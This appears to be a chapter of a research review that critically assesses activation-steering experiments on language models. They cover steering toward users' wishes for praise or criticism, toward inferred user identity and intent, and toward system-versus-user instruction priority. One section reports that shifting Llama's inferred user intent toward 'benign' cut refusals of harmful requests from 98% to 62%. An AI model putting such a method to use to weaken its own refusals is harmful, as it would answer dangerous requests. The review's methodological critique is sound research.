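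A warmer reply contains more praise words whatever caused the warmth, so the researcher can measure the probability of those words on fixed passages instead. The passages should be unrelated to the user's essay, such as restaurant reviews, and the researcher records how probable "wonderful" is at each position. The text is the same at every dose, so any increase in probability comes from the vector.

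| Measure | Representational | Lexical | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and marks | Both rise, and both fall at negative doses | Warmth follows the praise words; marks rise only if the wording leads to them | Changes appear as quality falls, often with the same sign at negative doses |
| Praise words in unrelated passages | Little change | Rise from the lowest doses | No consistent rise |
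| Coherence | Steady while warmth rises | Steady at first, then falls as words repeat | Falls before or along with the change in warmth |
| Arithmetic | Steady | Steady | Falls |

The smallest doses that change behaviour are especially useful for ruling out disruption. In the simplified model of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the loss in predictive accuracy grows with the square of the dose when the dose is small. Halving a small dose therefore cuts the damage to a quarter but only halves an effect proportional to the dose. In real models, the loss was also U-shaped around a dose of zero. If warmth rises from 4 to 6 by a dose of 1, while coherence and arithmetic scores stay level until a dose of 3, disruption is a poor explanation for that two-point rise in warmth.

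To test the lexical explanation, the researcher can add a word-only curve. At each dose, the researcher directly boosts the unsteered model's praise words until their probability in the fixed passages matches their probability under steering. If warmth and marks rise as much as they did with the vector, word bias is enough to explain the result. If the word-only curve reaches a warmth of 5 when the vector reaches 8, most of the effect has another cause. That cause could still be an instruction to praise the essay or a more cheerful assistant, since both would produce the pattern in the representational column. The same limit applies to the dose results for users' wishes in the next section.

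## What happened when a vector was labelled as the user's wish for praise or criticism?

Kwon ran a real version of the praise experiment, in which users had made something, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. Kwon concludes that language models reliably represent which of the two a user wants, that some fail to act on it, and that steering can make them do so. There is good evidence that the models hold information about the user's wish, but much weaker evidence, which varies by model, that the vector works by changing that information.

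### Two messages with the same ending

Each message began with a clause that expressed the wish. For example, one user was proud of the birdhouse, while another wanted to hear its flaws before publishing. Both messages then ended with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon wrote eight openings for each wish and used 60 objects, which gave 120 messages. None included the work itself, so the model could offer feedback but had nothing specific to criticise.

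Kwon recorded the residual stream of Qwen2.5 3B just before its reply, trained a probe on messages with seven pairs of openings, and tested it on messages with the eighth, so the probe couldn't rely on wording from its training data. A word-count classifier scored 0.48 on this test, about the same as guessing. The probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24 of 36, while probes trained on shuffled labels never scored above 0.61. The probe reached 1.00 in all six models that Kwon steered.

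The word-count classifier's score alone proves little, because such a classifier can't recognise synonyms. The rise in the probe's accuracy with depth is more informative. In a version without held-out wording, the probe was already perfect at layer 6, as we would expect if it relied on the words themselves. With new wording it needed later layers, so the model had evidently computed something that the different openings shared.

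That shared feature might have been the presence of an instruction, because "be blunt" is a request and the recognition openings expressed pride without requesting anything. Kwon therefore rewrote the recognition openings as requests to celebrate. The probe still scored at least 0.95 at its best layer in four models, compared with 0.69 for word counts. In another set of messages, users only implied their wish, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or that it was going in a portfolio. Probes identified the implied wish 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for word counts.

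Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe might be detecting warmth rather than the user's wish. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored 0.83 in Qwen 3B but only 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, where chance is 0.5. The evidence that the probe detects the wish is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

### The vector that failed and the one that worked

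Without steering, Qwen 3B respected the wish for recognition in 65% of its replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. Kwon detected these offers with a list of words and phrases, then checked the list against three human raters, one of them Kwon, who judged 60 replies without knowing which were steered. The list agreed with the majority of raters 88% of the time, and by the raters' own judgement steering raised respect for the wish from 0.71 to 1.00. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on using the list to measure it, but a vector that only made words like "feedback" less probable could satisfy human raters too.

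Kwon first tried a difference-of-means vector at layer 24, where the probe performed best. It failed, and stronger steering tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon then replaced the vector with the weights of a logistic classifier, searched for a better layer, and chose layer 30.

The two kinds of vector can point in quite different directions. If both groups of activations scatter around their averages in the same way, with covariance $\Sigma$, the ideal classifier weights are

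$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} v,$$

where $v$ is the difference-of-means vector. Suppose the groups differ by one unit along each of two uncorrelated directions, but the variance within each group is 1 along the first and 9 along the second. The difference-of-means vector gives the directions equal weight, while the classifier gives the first nine times as much. This makes it better at telling the groups apart, but it doesn't guarantee that later layers use the direction it finds.

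Kwon says the study did not isolate which change mattered, but a later sweep across layers suggests it was the change in layer. With Kwon's standard procedure, which uses the classifier's weights, steering at layer 24 left respect for the user's wish at 0.67, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 1.00.

At layer 30, the effect grew with the dose.

| Dose | Respected the wish for recognition | 95% confidence interval |
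|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.53–0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.72–0.92 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95–1.00 |

These are large interventions. Kwon scaled the vector to the average length of the residual stream at that layer, so a dose of 1 adds a vector of that length. The text lost coherence at a dose of 1.5, not far above the most effective dose.

Steering began to work at about layer 28, which also fits a lexical explanation. Using the logit lens on Qwen 3B, Kwon found that the probability of friendly opening words stayed flat until that layer, then jumped. Kwon takes this as the point where the represented wish starts to affect the reply, but a vector that promoted friendly openings might also work best there. Kwon added the vector wherever the model was about to choose a token, so it could directly affect every word of the reply.

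In Llama, the probe was nearly perfect by layer 10, and steering clearly worked from layer 14. Kwon sees the gap in both models as a sign that the models represent the user's wish before they use it, but concedes that the same kind of gap is common for features a model does act on.

### Three models improved clearly

Kwon repeated the experiment on five more models, choosing a layer for each and cutting the replies off at 40 tokens.

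| Model | Layer | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30 of 36 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 of 28 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41 of 48 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 of 32 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 of 32 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

In the first three models, the confidence intervals before and after steering don't overlap. The other three already followed the user's wish most of the time, so they had little room to improve. This split doesn't favor either explanation, because a vector that only suppressed offers of feedback would also have little effect on a model that rarely made them.

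For Qwen 3B and Llama, Kwon also chose the layer and dose on one set of objects and tested them on another. Respect for the wish rose from 0.70 to 1.00 in Qwen 3B and from 0.53 to 0.87 in Llama, so the gains in those two models didn't come from choosing the layer on the test messages. Kwon didn't run this check on the other four models. On 23 messages that Kwon wrote without a template, the Qwen 3B vector raised respect for the wish from 0.62 to 1.00.

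### How close the random vectors came

To test the disruption explanation, Kwon steered replies to 24 messages towards criticism and, separately, towards recognition. Qwen 3B offered feedback in 17 replies when steered towards criticism and in 3 when steered towards recognition. For Qwen 7B, the counts were 19 and 3. The score was the difference between the two counts, which was 14 for Qwen 3B and 16 for Qwen 7B.

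None of 48 random vectors of the same length matched either score, which gives a p-value of 0.02, the lowest possible with 48 controls. Most had small effects, in both directions, but the best scored 13 and 15, one reply short of the labelled vector in each model. Kwon also picked the layer that suited the labelled vector and tested the random ones only there, so the p-value is somewhat too low. Vectors built from shuffled labels scored at most 10 and 9, although in an earlier run one of twelve tied with the labelled vector on Qwen 7B.

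An arbitrary push of that size usually didn't produce the effect, which is evidence against disruption, though less decisive evidence than "none of 48" suggests.

The result also depends on how long the replies are. Kwon ran the comparison at 45 tokens and later repeated parts of it at 100.

| Model | Labelled vector, 45 tokens | Best random vector, 45 tokens | Labelled vector, 100 tokens | Best random vector, 100 tokens |
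|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 15 | 14 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | tied with random | tied with labelled | 7 | 3 |

Llama passed only with longer replies, and Qwen 3B only with shorter ones. When Kwon steered Qwen 3B towards recognition, 3 of 24 replies offered feedback within 45 tokens and 17 of 24 did within 100. The headline figure of 0.98 therefore describes roughly the first 30 words of a reply. If the model represented the user as wanting only recognition, it would have no obvious reason to offer feedback after two sentences. Some of these late offers may be stock chatbot closing lines, since Kwon's list also counts offers of help. Even so, the pattern in Qwen 3B looks more like a bias towards a friendly opening than a lasting change in how the model represents what the user wants.

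### Did the vector only change the opening words?

Kwon tested that possibility in three ways. In each test, Kwon either looked at the reply without its opening or used an "opener direction", which is the difference between the unembedding rows of words that begin an acknowledgement and those of words that begin an offer of feedback.

The steering vector was nearly orthogonal to the opener direction, with absolute cosines of 0.001 in Qwen 7B, 0.034 in Llama and 0.138 in Qwen 3B. Kwon treats all three as small, but the Qwen 3B figure deserves more caution. It is well above the cosine of about 0.02 that a random vector would typically have with any given direction in that model's 2,048-dimensional residual stream. In the tool-choice experiment, directions with cosines about as small as Qwen 3B's carried nearly all of the last-layer effect. Kwon's layer 30 is not the last layer, but only six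 follow it.

Kwon also steered with the opener direction itself, at the same length as the original vector. In Llama this did almost nothing, and every reply stayed coherent. Only about 3% of the original vector's length lies along this direction, which had no visible effect even at full length, so this is strong evidence that the original vector doesn't work by directly boosting those openings. In the Qwen models the opener vector made the text incoherent, with only 2 of 24 replies still coherent in Qwen 7B, so the comparison provides little evidence about them. A shorter vector would have been a fairer test.

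Finally, Kwon deleted the first sentence of each 100-token reply and scored the rest. Qwen 7B still scored 14, Llama fell from 7 to 4, and Qwen 3B fell from 4 to −2. So in Qwen 7B, steering changed more than the opening sentence.

The vector may still have acted through the opening sentence. Kwon deleted that sentence only after the model had finished writing, so the rest of the reply was a continuation of it. Like "To" in the mathematics experiment, "Congratulations" might have influenced everything after it. Starting the unsteered model's reply with the same sentence would test this. The vector was also present throughout the reply, so it could have kept making words such as "suggestions" less likely, and deleting the opening sentence would not remove that effect.

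A direct boost to friendly openings is therefore unlikely to explain the results for Llama and Qwen 7B, but it could still explain those for Qwen 3B. A broader lexical explanation, that later layers turn the vector into a preference for some words over others, is still possible for all three models.

### Requested criticism fell too

Kwon then applied the same vector, still pointing towards recognition, to messages from users who had asked for criticism. The table gives the share of replies that offered feedback. For users who wanted recognition, this share includes every reply that did not respect that wish.

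| Model | Wanted recognition: unsteered | Wanted recognition: steered | Asked for criticism: unsteered | Asked for criticism: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The steered Qwen models hardly ever offered feedback, even to users who had asked them to be blunt. Llama kept more of the requested criticism, and Kwon says it largely survived. But Llama's rate fell by 26 percentage points for users who wanted criticism and 28 for those who didn't, so the vector wasn't selective for unwanted feedback in Llama either.

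The result fits two explanations and can't show which is right. The more obvious one is that the vector suppresses feedback whatever the user wants, in which case its label is wrong. The other, which Kwon suggests, is that the steered wish overrides the written request. If steering made the model represent the user as wanting recognition, the model should withhold criticism from everyone, including people who had asked for it. A general suppression of feedback would cause the same loss.

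The result would also fit a vector that stands for an instruction such as "just acknowledge this". Telling Qwen 3B explicitly what the user wanted raised respect for the wish to 0.93, statistically indistinguishable from steering, while a vague prompt to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 0.45. The vector might also stand for the absence of a request for criticism, since only the users who wanted criticism made a request in the main set. Kwon balanced the requests for the probe but doesn't report steering with a vector built from the balanced messages.

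A model can represent a distinction that a steering vector does not separate. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built a vector to stop Llama 3 8B from agreeing with whatever users said. The vector sharply reduced agreement on matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs, but also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. Flattering and factual agreement occupied largely different regions of the model's activation space, but the vector overlapped equally with both. Kwon's models may likewise represent which users want criticism, while the vector reduces criticism for everyone.

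### Does a low cosine separate the wish from the behaviour?

Kwon's main reply to the suppression reading is that the steering vector has little overlap with a direction for offering feedback. Kwon found that direction by training a second classifier to distinguish replies that offered feedback from replies that didn't, regardless of what the user wanted. Its cosine with the steering vector was only 0.09 to 0.13 in the three models. Kwon calls this decisive evidence that the vector represents the user's wish and isn't a general control for feedback.

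Measurement error could produce a cosine that low. Kwon estimated the feedback direction from the model's default replies and acknowledges that the estimate is noisy. If the two true directions were identical, but each estimate had a cosine of 0.35 with the true direction and the errors were unrelated, the estimates would have a cosine of only about 0.12 ($0.35^2$) with each other. For comparison, random vectors gave cosines of 0.01 to 0.09.

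A more basic problem is that the cosine compares the vectors at the layer where the researcher adds them, before the later layers have acted. Suppose the recognition vector is $(1, 0)$ and the direction for offering feedback is $(0, 1)$, so their cosine is zero. If the later layers turn $(x, y)$ into $(x, y - x)$, the recognition vector becomes $(1, -1)$ and lowers the feedback coordinate by 1, as much as subtracting the feedback direction would.

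Something similar happens with refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built eleven vectors from different kinds of request that a model should turn down, such as harmful, unanswerable or incomplete ones. Most pairs of vectors had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet all eleven increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and they differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Refusal rates were close to their maximum at the reported doses, which may hide some differences between the vectors. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed more directly that removing one of two perpendicular directions can change how strongly the other appears in later layers.

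Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, report similar effects from pairs of vectors with cosines as low as −0.54. Vectors that point in largely opposite directions should have opposite effects, so the similarity may only mean that neither vector had much effect.

In the broadest test, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models, including Qwen2.5 7B, towards about 50 behaviours each and had a language model score the replies for 67 behaviours. The cosine between two behaviours' vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in how strongly steering one affected the other, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among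 pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A cosine can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions.

Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal. Li and colleagues had found a close relationship between the two in five of six models, so cosines may be informative for some sets of vectors, but they are not reliable enough to support Kwon's argument.

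A better check would follow the vector through the network. From ordinary, unsteered text, Ong and colleagues learned a matrix $W$ that approximates how activations change between the steered layer and a later one. They then trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$ at the later layer and predicted the side effect as

$$\hat{M}_j = r_j \cdot W v.$$

For the side effects it ranked as largest, this method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Kwon could apply it by carrying the recognition vector a few layers forward and comparing the result with a feedback probe at that layer.

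The most direct way to test whether two behaviours can be separated is to steer one and measure the other. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering Llama 3.1 8B changed its rate of excessive praise by almost 39 percentage points on average and affected agreement less, which is behavioural evidence that the two can be separated. Kwon's test on requested criticism is an experiment of this kind, and in the Qwen models the effect on unwanted feedback was not separate from the effect on feedback in general. The low cosine doesn't overturn that result, but it leaves open whether the models withheld feedback because they represented a different wish or because the vector suppressed feedback directly.

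### Two other pairs of wishes

Kwon also tried to steer between a user who wants support with a difficulty and one who wants help solving it. The messages only implied the wish, and word counts identified it 57% of the time, compared with 71% to 86% for probes across the six models. Steering towards support made the replies fit that wish more often. Taken alone, this result would have looked like a second success.

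The labelled vector did not clearly outperform random vectors. On the same kind of score as before, it reached 6 in Qwen 3B (p = 0.31) and 11 in Phi-3.5-mini (p = 0.14), while the best random vectors reached 19 and 16. If Kwon again used 48 random vectors, about 14 of them matched or beat the labelled one in Qwen and about 6 did in Phi. Disruption, or an accidental push in a useful direction, is enough to explain the result. Kwon reports a null result and claims only that the models represent the wish. The probes were less accurate here than for recognition and criticism, so a cleaner vector might have done better.

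Steering worked better for users who wanted to vent rather than solve a problem. Qwen 3B respected the wish to vent 70% of the time without steering and 98% with it. Llama's rate rose from 88% to 98%, but the confidence intervals overlapped. However, word counts alone could identify these wishes 79% of the time, even with held-out wording, and Kwon reports no results with random vectors for this pair of wishes.

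Kwon doubts that better wording could fix this, because people can hardly ask to vent, or ask someone to celebrate, without using words for venting or celebrating. A researcher can't remove those words from the messages without leaving the wish unstated. Kwon did leave the wish unstated for support and help, and there the vector did no better than chance.

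## What happened when vectors were labelled as the model's beliefs about the user?

Kwon's vectors concerned what a user wanted from a single reply. Other researchers have built vectors for who the model takes the user to be, such as a woman, a teenager or someone with harmful intentions. In this work, a model's "belief" about the user usually means the answer it gives, or the probabilities it assigns, when asked about the user. Steering can change those answers, and in one experiment it also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. It is much less clear that the refusals fell because the belief changed.

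### Dashboards and personas

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an interface that displayed a Llama 2 chat model's apparent assumptions about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change them. They trained probes on conversations in which language models played users from each group, then used the probes' weights to steer the chat model. GPT-4 read pairs of replies steered towards contrasting groups and tried to tell which was which. With the better set of probes, GPT-4 was right on 93% to 100% of the 30 questions for each attribute, where guessing would give 50%.

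Some of the changes went beyond tone. When Chen and colleagues set the user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii. But GPT-4 could match a reply with a gender from a single word such as "dress", so the success rates don't show how much else in the reply changed.

One set of probes used activations from the end of the sentence "I think the gender of this user is", where the model is about to name a group. These probes identified the user's group slightly better than probes that used activations from the end of the user's message, but they were worse for steering.

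Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes after the same unfinished sentence, using introductions in which users stated their group. They then steered models towards the stated group in conversations that otherwise contained stereotypes about another group. When men talked about stereotypically female interests, steering Gemma 2 9B towards "male" raised the share of answers that mentioned only that gender from 46% to 81%. This share was measured with a keyword list, so a vector that promoted male words would also raise it. At the highest dose in one example, a story about the user's hobby turned into repetitive text about a "son". Steering towards "no information" often made answers mention the stereotyped group more, which is hard to explain if the vector had cleared the model's assumptions about the user.

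In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) linked such vectors to refusal. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to yes-or-no questions about the user's character, and randomly assigned the letters A and B to the answers. Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat responded to 39% of 100 disguised harmful requests.

| Persona of the user | Responded, vector added | Responded, vector subtracted |
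|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 23% | 53% |
| Unlawful | 32% | 48% |
| Altruistic | 38% | 38% |
| Law-abiding | 38% | 34% |
| Prefers coffee to tea | 45% | 40% |

Subtracting "selfish" had a large effect, but adding "altruistic" had none. The effects should have been similar if both vectors changed a belief about the user's character. The coffee vector, a control, raised the response rate more than adding any of the good-character vectors did, though a six-point difference on 100 requests could be chance.

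Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to wording, because altruism corresponded to "Yes" in one set of questions and unselfishness to "No" in the other. Vectors built from "Yes" answers resembled one another whatever the persona. This also weakens their check on the labels, which asked the model to judge whether the user had the trait. Adding a vector generally shifted the model towards "true" over "false", but a general tendency to agree would produce the same result.

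### How Belief Self-Distillation works

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, started from the model's own answers about its users instead of labels chosen by a researcher. Their method compresses those answers into a short vector and learns how to write the vector back into the model. It has four steps:

1. The model reads a conversation $c$ and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. They cover 13 attributes, including gender, income, emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. For attribute $a$, the probabilities of the options form the belief $b_a(c)$.
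2. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the conversation alone. The researchers take its residual stream $h_T(c)$ at one layer on the last token and multiply it by a matrix $A$. The result, $v_{\text{user}} = A h_T(c)$, has 128 numbers, compared with 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream.
3. A second copy, the student, sees a question about the user but not the conversation. Another matrix, $B$, expands the user vector to full size, and the researchers add it to the student's stream: $\tilde{h}_S = h_S + B v_{\text{user}}$.
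4. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the student's answers $\hat{b}_a(c)$ resemble the beliefs from step 1.

The training objective measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over conversations and attributes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\left[\sum_i b_{a,i}(c)\,\log\frac{b_{a,i}(c)}{\hat{b}_{a,i}(c)}\right].$$

Suppose the model gives 80% to "university" and 20% to "school" after reading a conversation. A student that gives 50% to each has a loss of 0.19, one that gives 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.03, and one that matches the model exactly has a loss of zero. The model's own weights never change. The student has access to the conversation only through the 128 numbers, so whatever it gets right about that particular user must have come from them.

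A vector trained to reproduce multiple-choice answers could easily learn the answer letters instead of beliefs about the user. Holmov and colleagues guarded against this by asking about each attribute in at least four layouts and rotating the options through the letters before averaging. When an attribute has three options, the four layouts repeat one order, so a small letter preference could remain.

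The beliefs also varied somewhat with the layout. On average, 72% to 78% of layouts agreed with the majority answer, depending on the model. Agreement was higher for the user's intent, at 92% to 95%.

### Did steering change the beliefs?

Holmov and colleagues steered a belief by taking the difference of means between the user vectors for two contrasting answers and writing it into the model through $B$. They compared this with ordinary difference-of-means steering on the full residual stream and with random vectors, using the best dose for each method. The table shows how often the model's answer changed over 86 contrasts, such as male to female, with 50 test cases per contrast.

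| Model | User vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Disruption is a poor explanation for the Llama result. The user vector beat the best of three random directions in 18 of 20 comparisons, whereas another random vector would do so about a quarter of the time. Steering also depended on the learned matrix $B$. When the researchers replaced it with a random matrix that preserved lengths equally well, steering was less effective on 85 of the 86 contrasts in Llama.

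But $B$ had been trained to change answers to these very questions, while ordinary steering had not. The gap between 78% and 21% shows that training found directions that change the answers, but leaves open whether the model uses those directions when it forms a view of a user. The steering test also reused the question templates and option wordings from training, where "adversarial" sometimes appeared as "abusive" and "benign" as "harmless". Rotating the option letters can't show whether a vector favours options that contain such words. In free text, the method reproduced a story with a different protagonist and a changed film recommendation, but Holmov and colleagues present these as examples and don't measure how often such changes occur.

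Steering also affected beliefs it wasn't aimed at. In Llama, answers about the other 12 attributes changed 37% of the time, more often than ordinary steering changed the intended answer. Some of these changes are reasonable, since a user who seems hostile may also seem less trusting, but the average doesn't separate reasonable changes from indiscriminate ones.

The researchers also found that user vectors from different models are arranged similarly. After they fitted a rotation from one model's vectors to another's, a probe on the second model recovered the first model's belief in 53% to 54% of cases where the two disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. But all the models had read the same conversations, so shared topics could explain some of the similarity. No one steered the second model with the transferred vectors, so the result shows only that the belief can be read from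 them.

### Stated cues and natural conversations

Unusually for this field, Holmov and colleagues used about 27,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection and about 31,000 adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection as training material. To find out whether this choice mattered, they also made 15,000 artificial messages that opened with a statement about the user, such as "I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated task. They trained probes on each kind of text and tested them on both.

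The table gives macro-F1 scores for Llama. Macro-F1 balances false alarms against missed cases and gives every possible answer equal weight. Chance performance is about 0.34.

| What the probe learned from | Stated cues | Natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| The model's beliefs, full residual stream | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| The model's beliefs, user vector | 0.70 | 0.67 |

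Holmov and colleagues conclude that stated cues can induce representations that differ substantially from those in natural conversation. The 0.43 score is a serious concern for studies that build vectors from stated cues, but the test exaggerates the difference. Each answer had only four phrasings, and the researchers held out tasks rather than phrasings, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognising sentences from its training data. They also graded the probe against what the user had said for stated cues, but against the model's own multiple-choice answer for natural conversations.

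Probes trained on natural conversations still scored 0.72 on stated cues, so the two settings must share some information about the user. A probe trained on declarations may fail to learn it because the wording is easier to learn. The experiment compared probes and didn't test whether vectors from the two settings steer differently.

Hints about a user's identity avoid the stock phrases but bring in topics. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote conversations in which users hinted at their race, gender or age, for instance by mentioning Kwanzaa, and matched each with a neutral version. Every conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. In the strongest cases, the activations differed more between paired conversations when the recommendations changed more, with a correlation of up to 0.87.

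They then averaged the differences into a direction $\hat{v}$ for each attribute and reduced the stream's component along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha(\hat{v} \cdot h)\hat{v}.$$

In Qwen3 8B, subtracting the component along the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by up to 13 percentage points, while using a random direction changed it by 0.1. The largest reduction came at $\alpha = 5$. Since $\alpha = 1$ removes the component exactly, $\alpha = 5$ reverses it and makes it four times its original size, which is closer to steering away from the attribute than to deleting it.

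The effect was selective only in some models. In Mistral 7B, acting on the gender direction lowered gender-associated films by 17 points and left race-associated ones almost unchanged. In Qwen, race-associated and age-associated films fell together, by 13 and 10 points.

Even a selective effect can be explained in two ways. After a mention of Kwanzaa, a model might recommend films about Black culture because it has inferred the user's race, or because Kwanzaa is a topic in the conversation. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations. Holmov and colleagues' user vectors have the same problem, because conversations in which a model takes the user to be a woman will also differ in topic from those in which it takes the user to be a man.

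### Did the model refuse less because it trusted the user?

Holmov and colleagues' most important claim is that Llama's perception of its user is part of its safety mechanism. When they shifted the model's inferred user intent from adversarial towards benign, it refused 62% of a set of harmful requests instead of 98%, although the requests were the same. Since many refusals remained, they describe inferred intent as one influence on refusal among others.

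| Steering | Refusal rate | Specificity of replies (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.86 |
| Intent, adversarial to benign | 62% | 3.30 |
| Gender, female to male | 87% | 2.06 |
| Random directions (average of three) | 87% | 2.66 |

The gender vector is a good control because it tests whether writing any belief about the user into the model weakens refusal. It had the same effect as random directions, so disturbing the model in any direction could account for about 11 points of the 36-point drop. The other 25 points depend on the direction. Three random draws are too few to show how unusual that gap is, but it is wide enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

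A bigger problem is the label. The intent vector pointed almost the same way as three others:

- from sceptical of AI to trusting it
- from intolerant of AI errors to tolerant of them
- from a hostile style of interaction to a conversational one

The mean cosine between the four vectors was 0.91, an angle of roughly 25 degrees, so Holmov and colleagues use the intent vector to represent all four. The drop in refusals would then fit the label "this user tolerates mistakes" nearly as well as "this user means well".

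The four vectors may share something other than a belief about the user. Conversations that the model judged adversarial probably came mostly from WildJailbreak, and benign ones mostly from WildChat. If so, the intent vector contains much of the average difference between harmful and ordinary requests, which is close to the contrast Cheng and colleagues used to build a refusal vector. Even when the text of the request is fixed, steering might make the model represent it as less harmful, or weaken refusal directly, without changing what the model represents about the user. Holmov and colleagues don't report how much their vector overlaps with a refusal direction.

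The second piece of evidence has the same weakness. Across 390 prompts, position along the intent direction predicted with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse, but any good measure of how harmful a request is would also predict refusal.

The lexical explanation also remains possible. Neither the paper nor its appendix tests opening words or refusal phrases. A vector could lower the refusal rate just by making the stock openings of refusals less probable. Rotating the answer letters doesn't rule this out, because the rotation applies to the multiple-choice questions and these replies were free text. The gender control doesn't rule it out either, since a vector for gender has no obvious reason to affect the words of a refusal.

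Ghandeharioun and colleagues had examined the model's view of the user more directly, by inserting activations steered away from "selfish" into a new prompt and having the model complete a sentence about the user's motives. "Good" became more probable relative to "bad" than it did with activations steered towards "selfish". In longer descriptions, the model also attributed innocent purposes to the requests. For example, it described a user who asked about imitating popular brands as trying to avoid plagiarism. These results are consistent with a change in how the model represents the user. However, a vector that promotes favourable words could also make "good" more probable, and the longer descriptions mix the user's motives with the meaning of the request.

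### Steering between the developer and the user

Chatbots also have to handle conflicts between developers' and users' instructions. Developers usually give theirs in a system message, which comes before anything the user writes. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory instructions from the two sources, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain English. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of these conflicts.

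A probe nevertheless predicted from the model's activations which side would win, with 97% accuracy when the two outcomes were balanced. Much of that accuracy was achievable without the activations, since a classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the instructions reached 80%.

For steering, the researchers trained a separate classifier on each of four conflicts and averaged the weights. At a dose of 7, the averaged vector raised the share of usable replies that followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes on these four conflicts reached only 15.6%. As in Kwon's experiment, how accurately a direction worked as a probe poorly predicted how well it steered.

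Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran every conflict both ways, swapping which instruction came from the system. A vector that always pushes the model toward the same format should help in only one arrangement. Steering worked in both arrangements for bulleted or numbered lists, and for replies that had to start with "Hello" or "Greetings". For JSON, the steered model followed the system instruction 85% of the time when that instruction was to use plain English, but hardly ever when it was to use JSON. The conflict over verb tense also improved in only one arrangement. For JSON and verb tense, then, a push toward one format or tense explains the results as well as deference to the developer does.

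Strong doses sometimes satisfied the automatic checker while distorting the content. In one case, the system required the present tense and the user asked for ways to save money on a tight budget. At a dose of 5, the model replied in the future tense that the user would not be able to find any. The checker counted past-tense verbs, found too few, and recorded that the model had obeyed the system. In another case, the model began its reply with "Hello", as required, then said it couldn't engage in conversation and gave a much shorter answer than it had without steering.

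With a different vector, the raw score for following the system reached 27.6% when 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. The researchers' main score excludes broken replies, but a filter for broken text can miss a fluent answer that no longer addresses the question.

An earlier study had swapped the instructions and found that a vector's label was misleading. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, built a vector meant to make the same Llama model obey the system message and tested it on a question about the capital of China. When the system asked for fewer than five words and the user for more than 30, strong steering shortened the answer. When the requests were swapped, steering still shortened the answer, against the system's instruction. Zeng interprets the vector as strengthening instruction-following regardless of who gives the instruction. A push towards shorter answers would also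 fit these results, and random vectors also shortened the answer in the first arrangement.

Even a vector that worked in every arrangement might not represent the developer's authority. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out that the source of an instruction determines its position, role and label together. In their tests on tool use and file writing, a policy placed first in the system message won less often than the same text placed first as a labelled user message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' system instruction always came before the user's, so a vector that favoured whichever instruction came first would have looked like one that favoured the developer.

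## What further tests can tie the effect to the represented goal?

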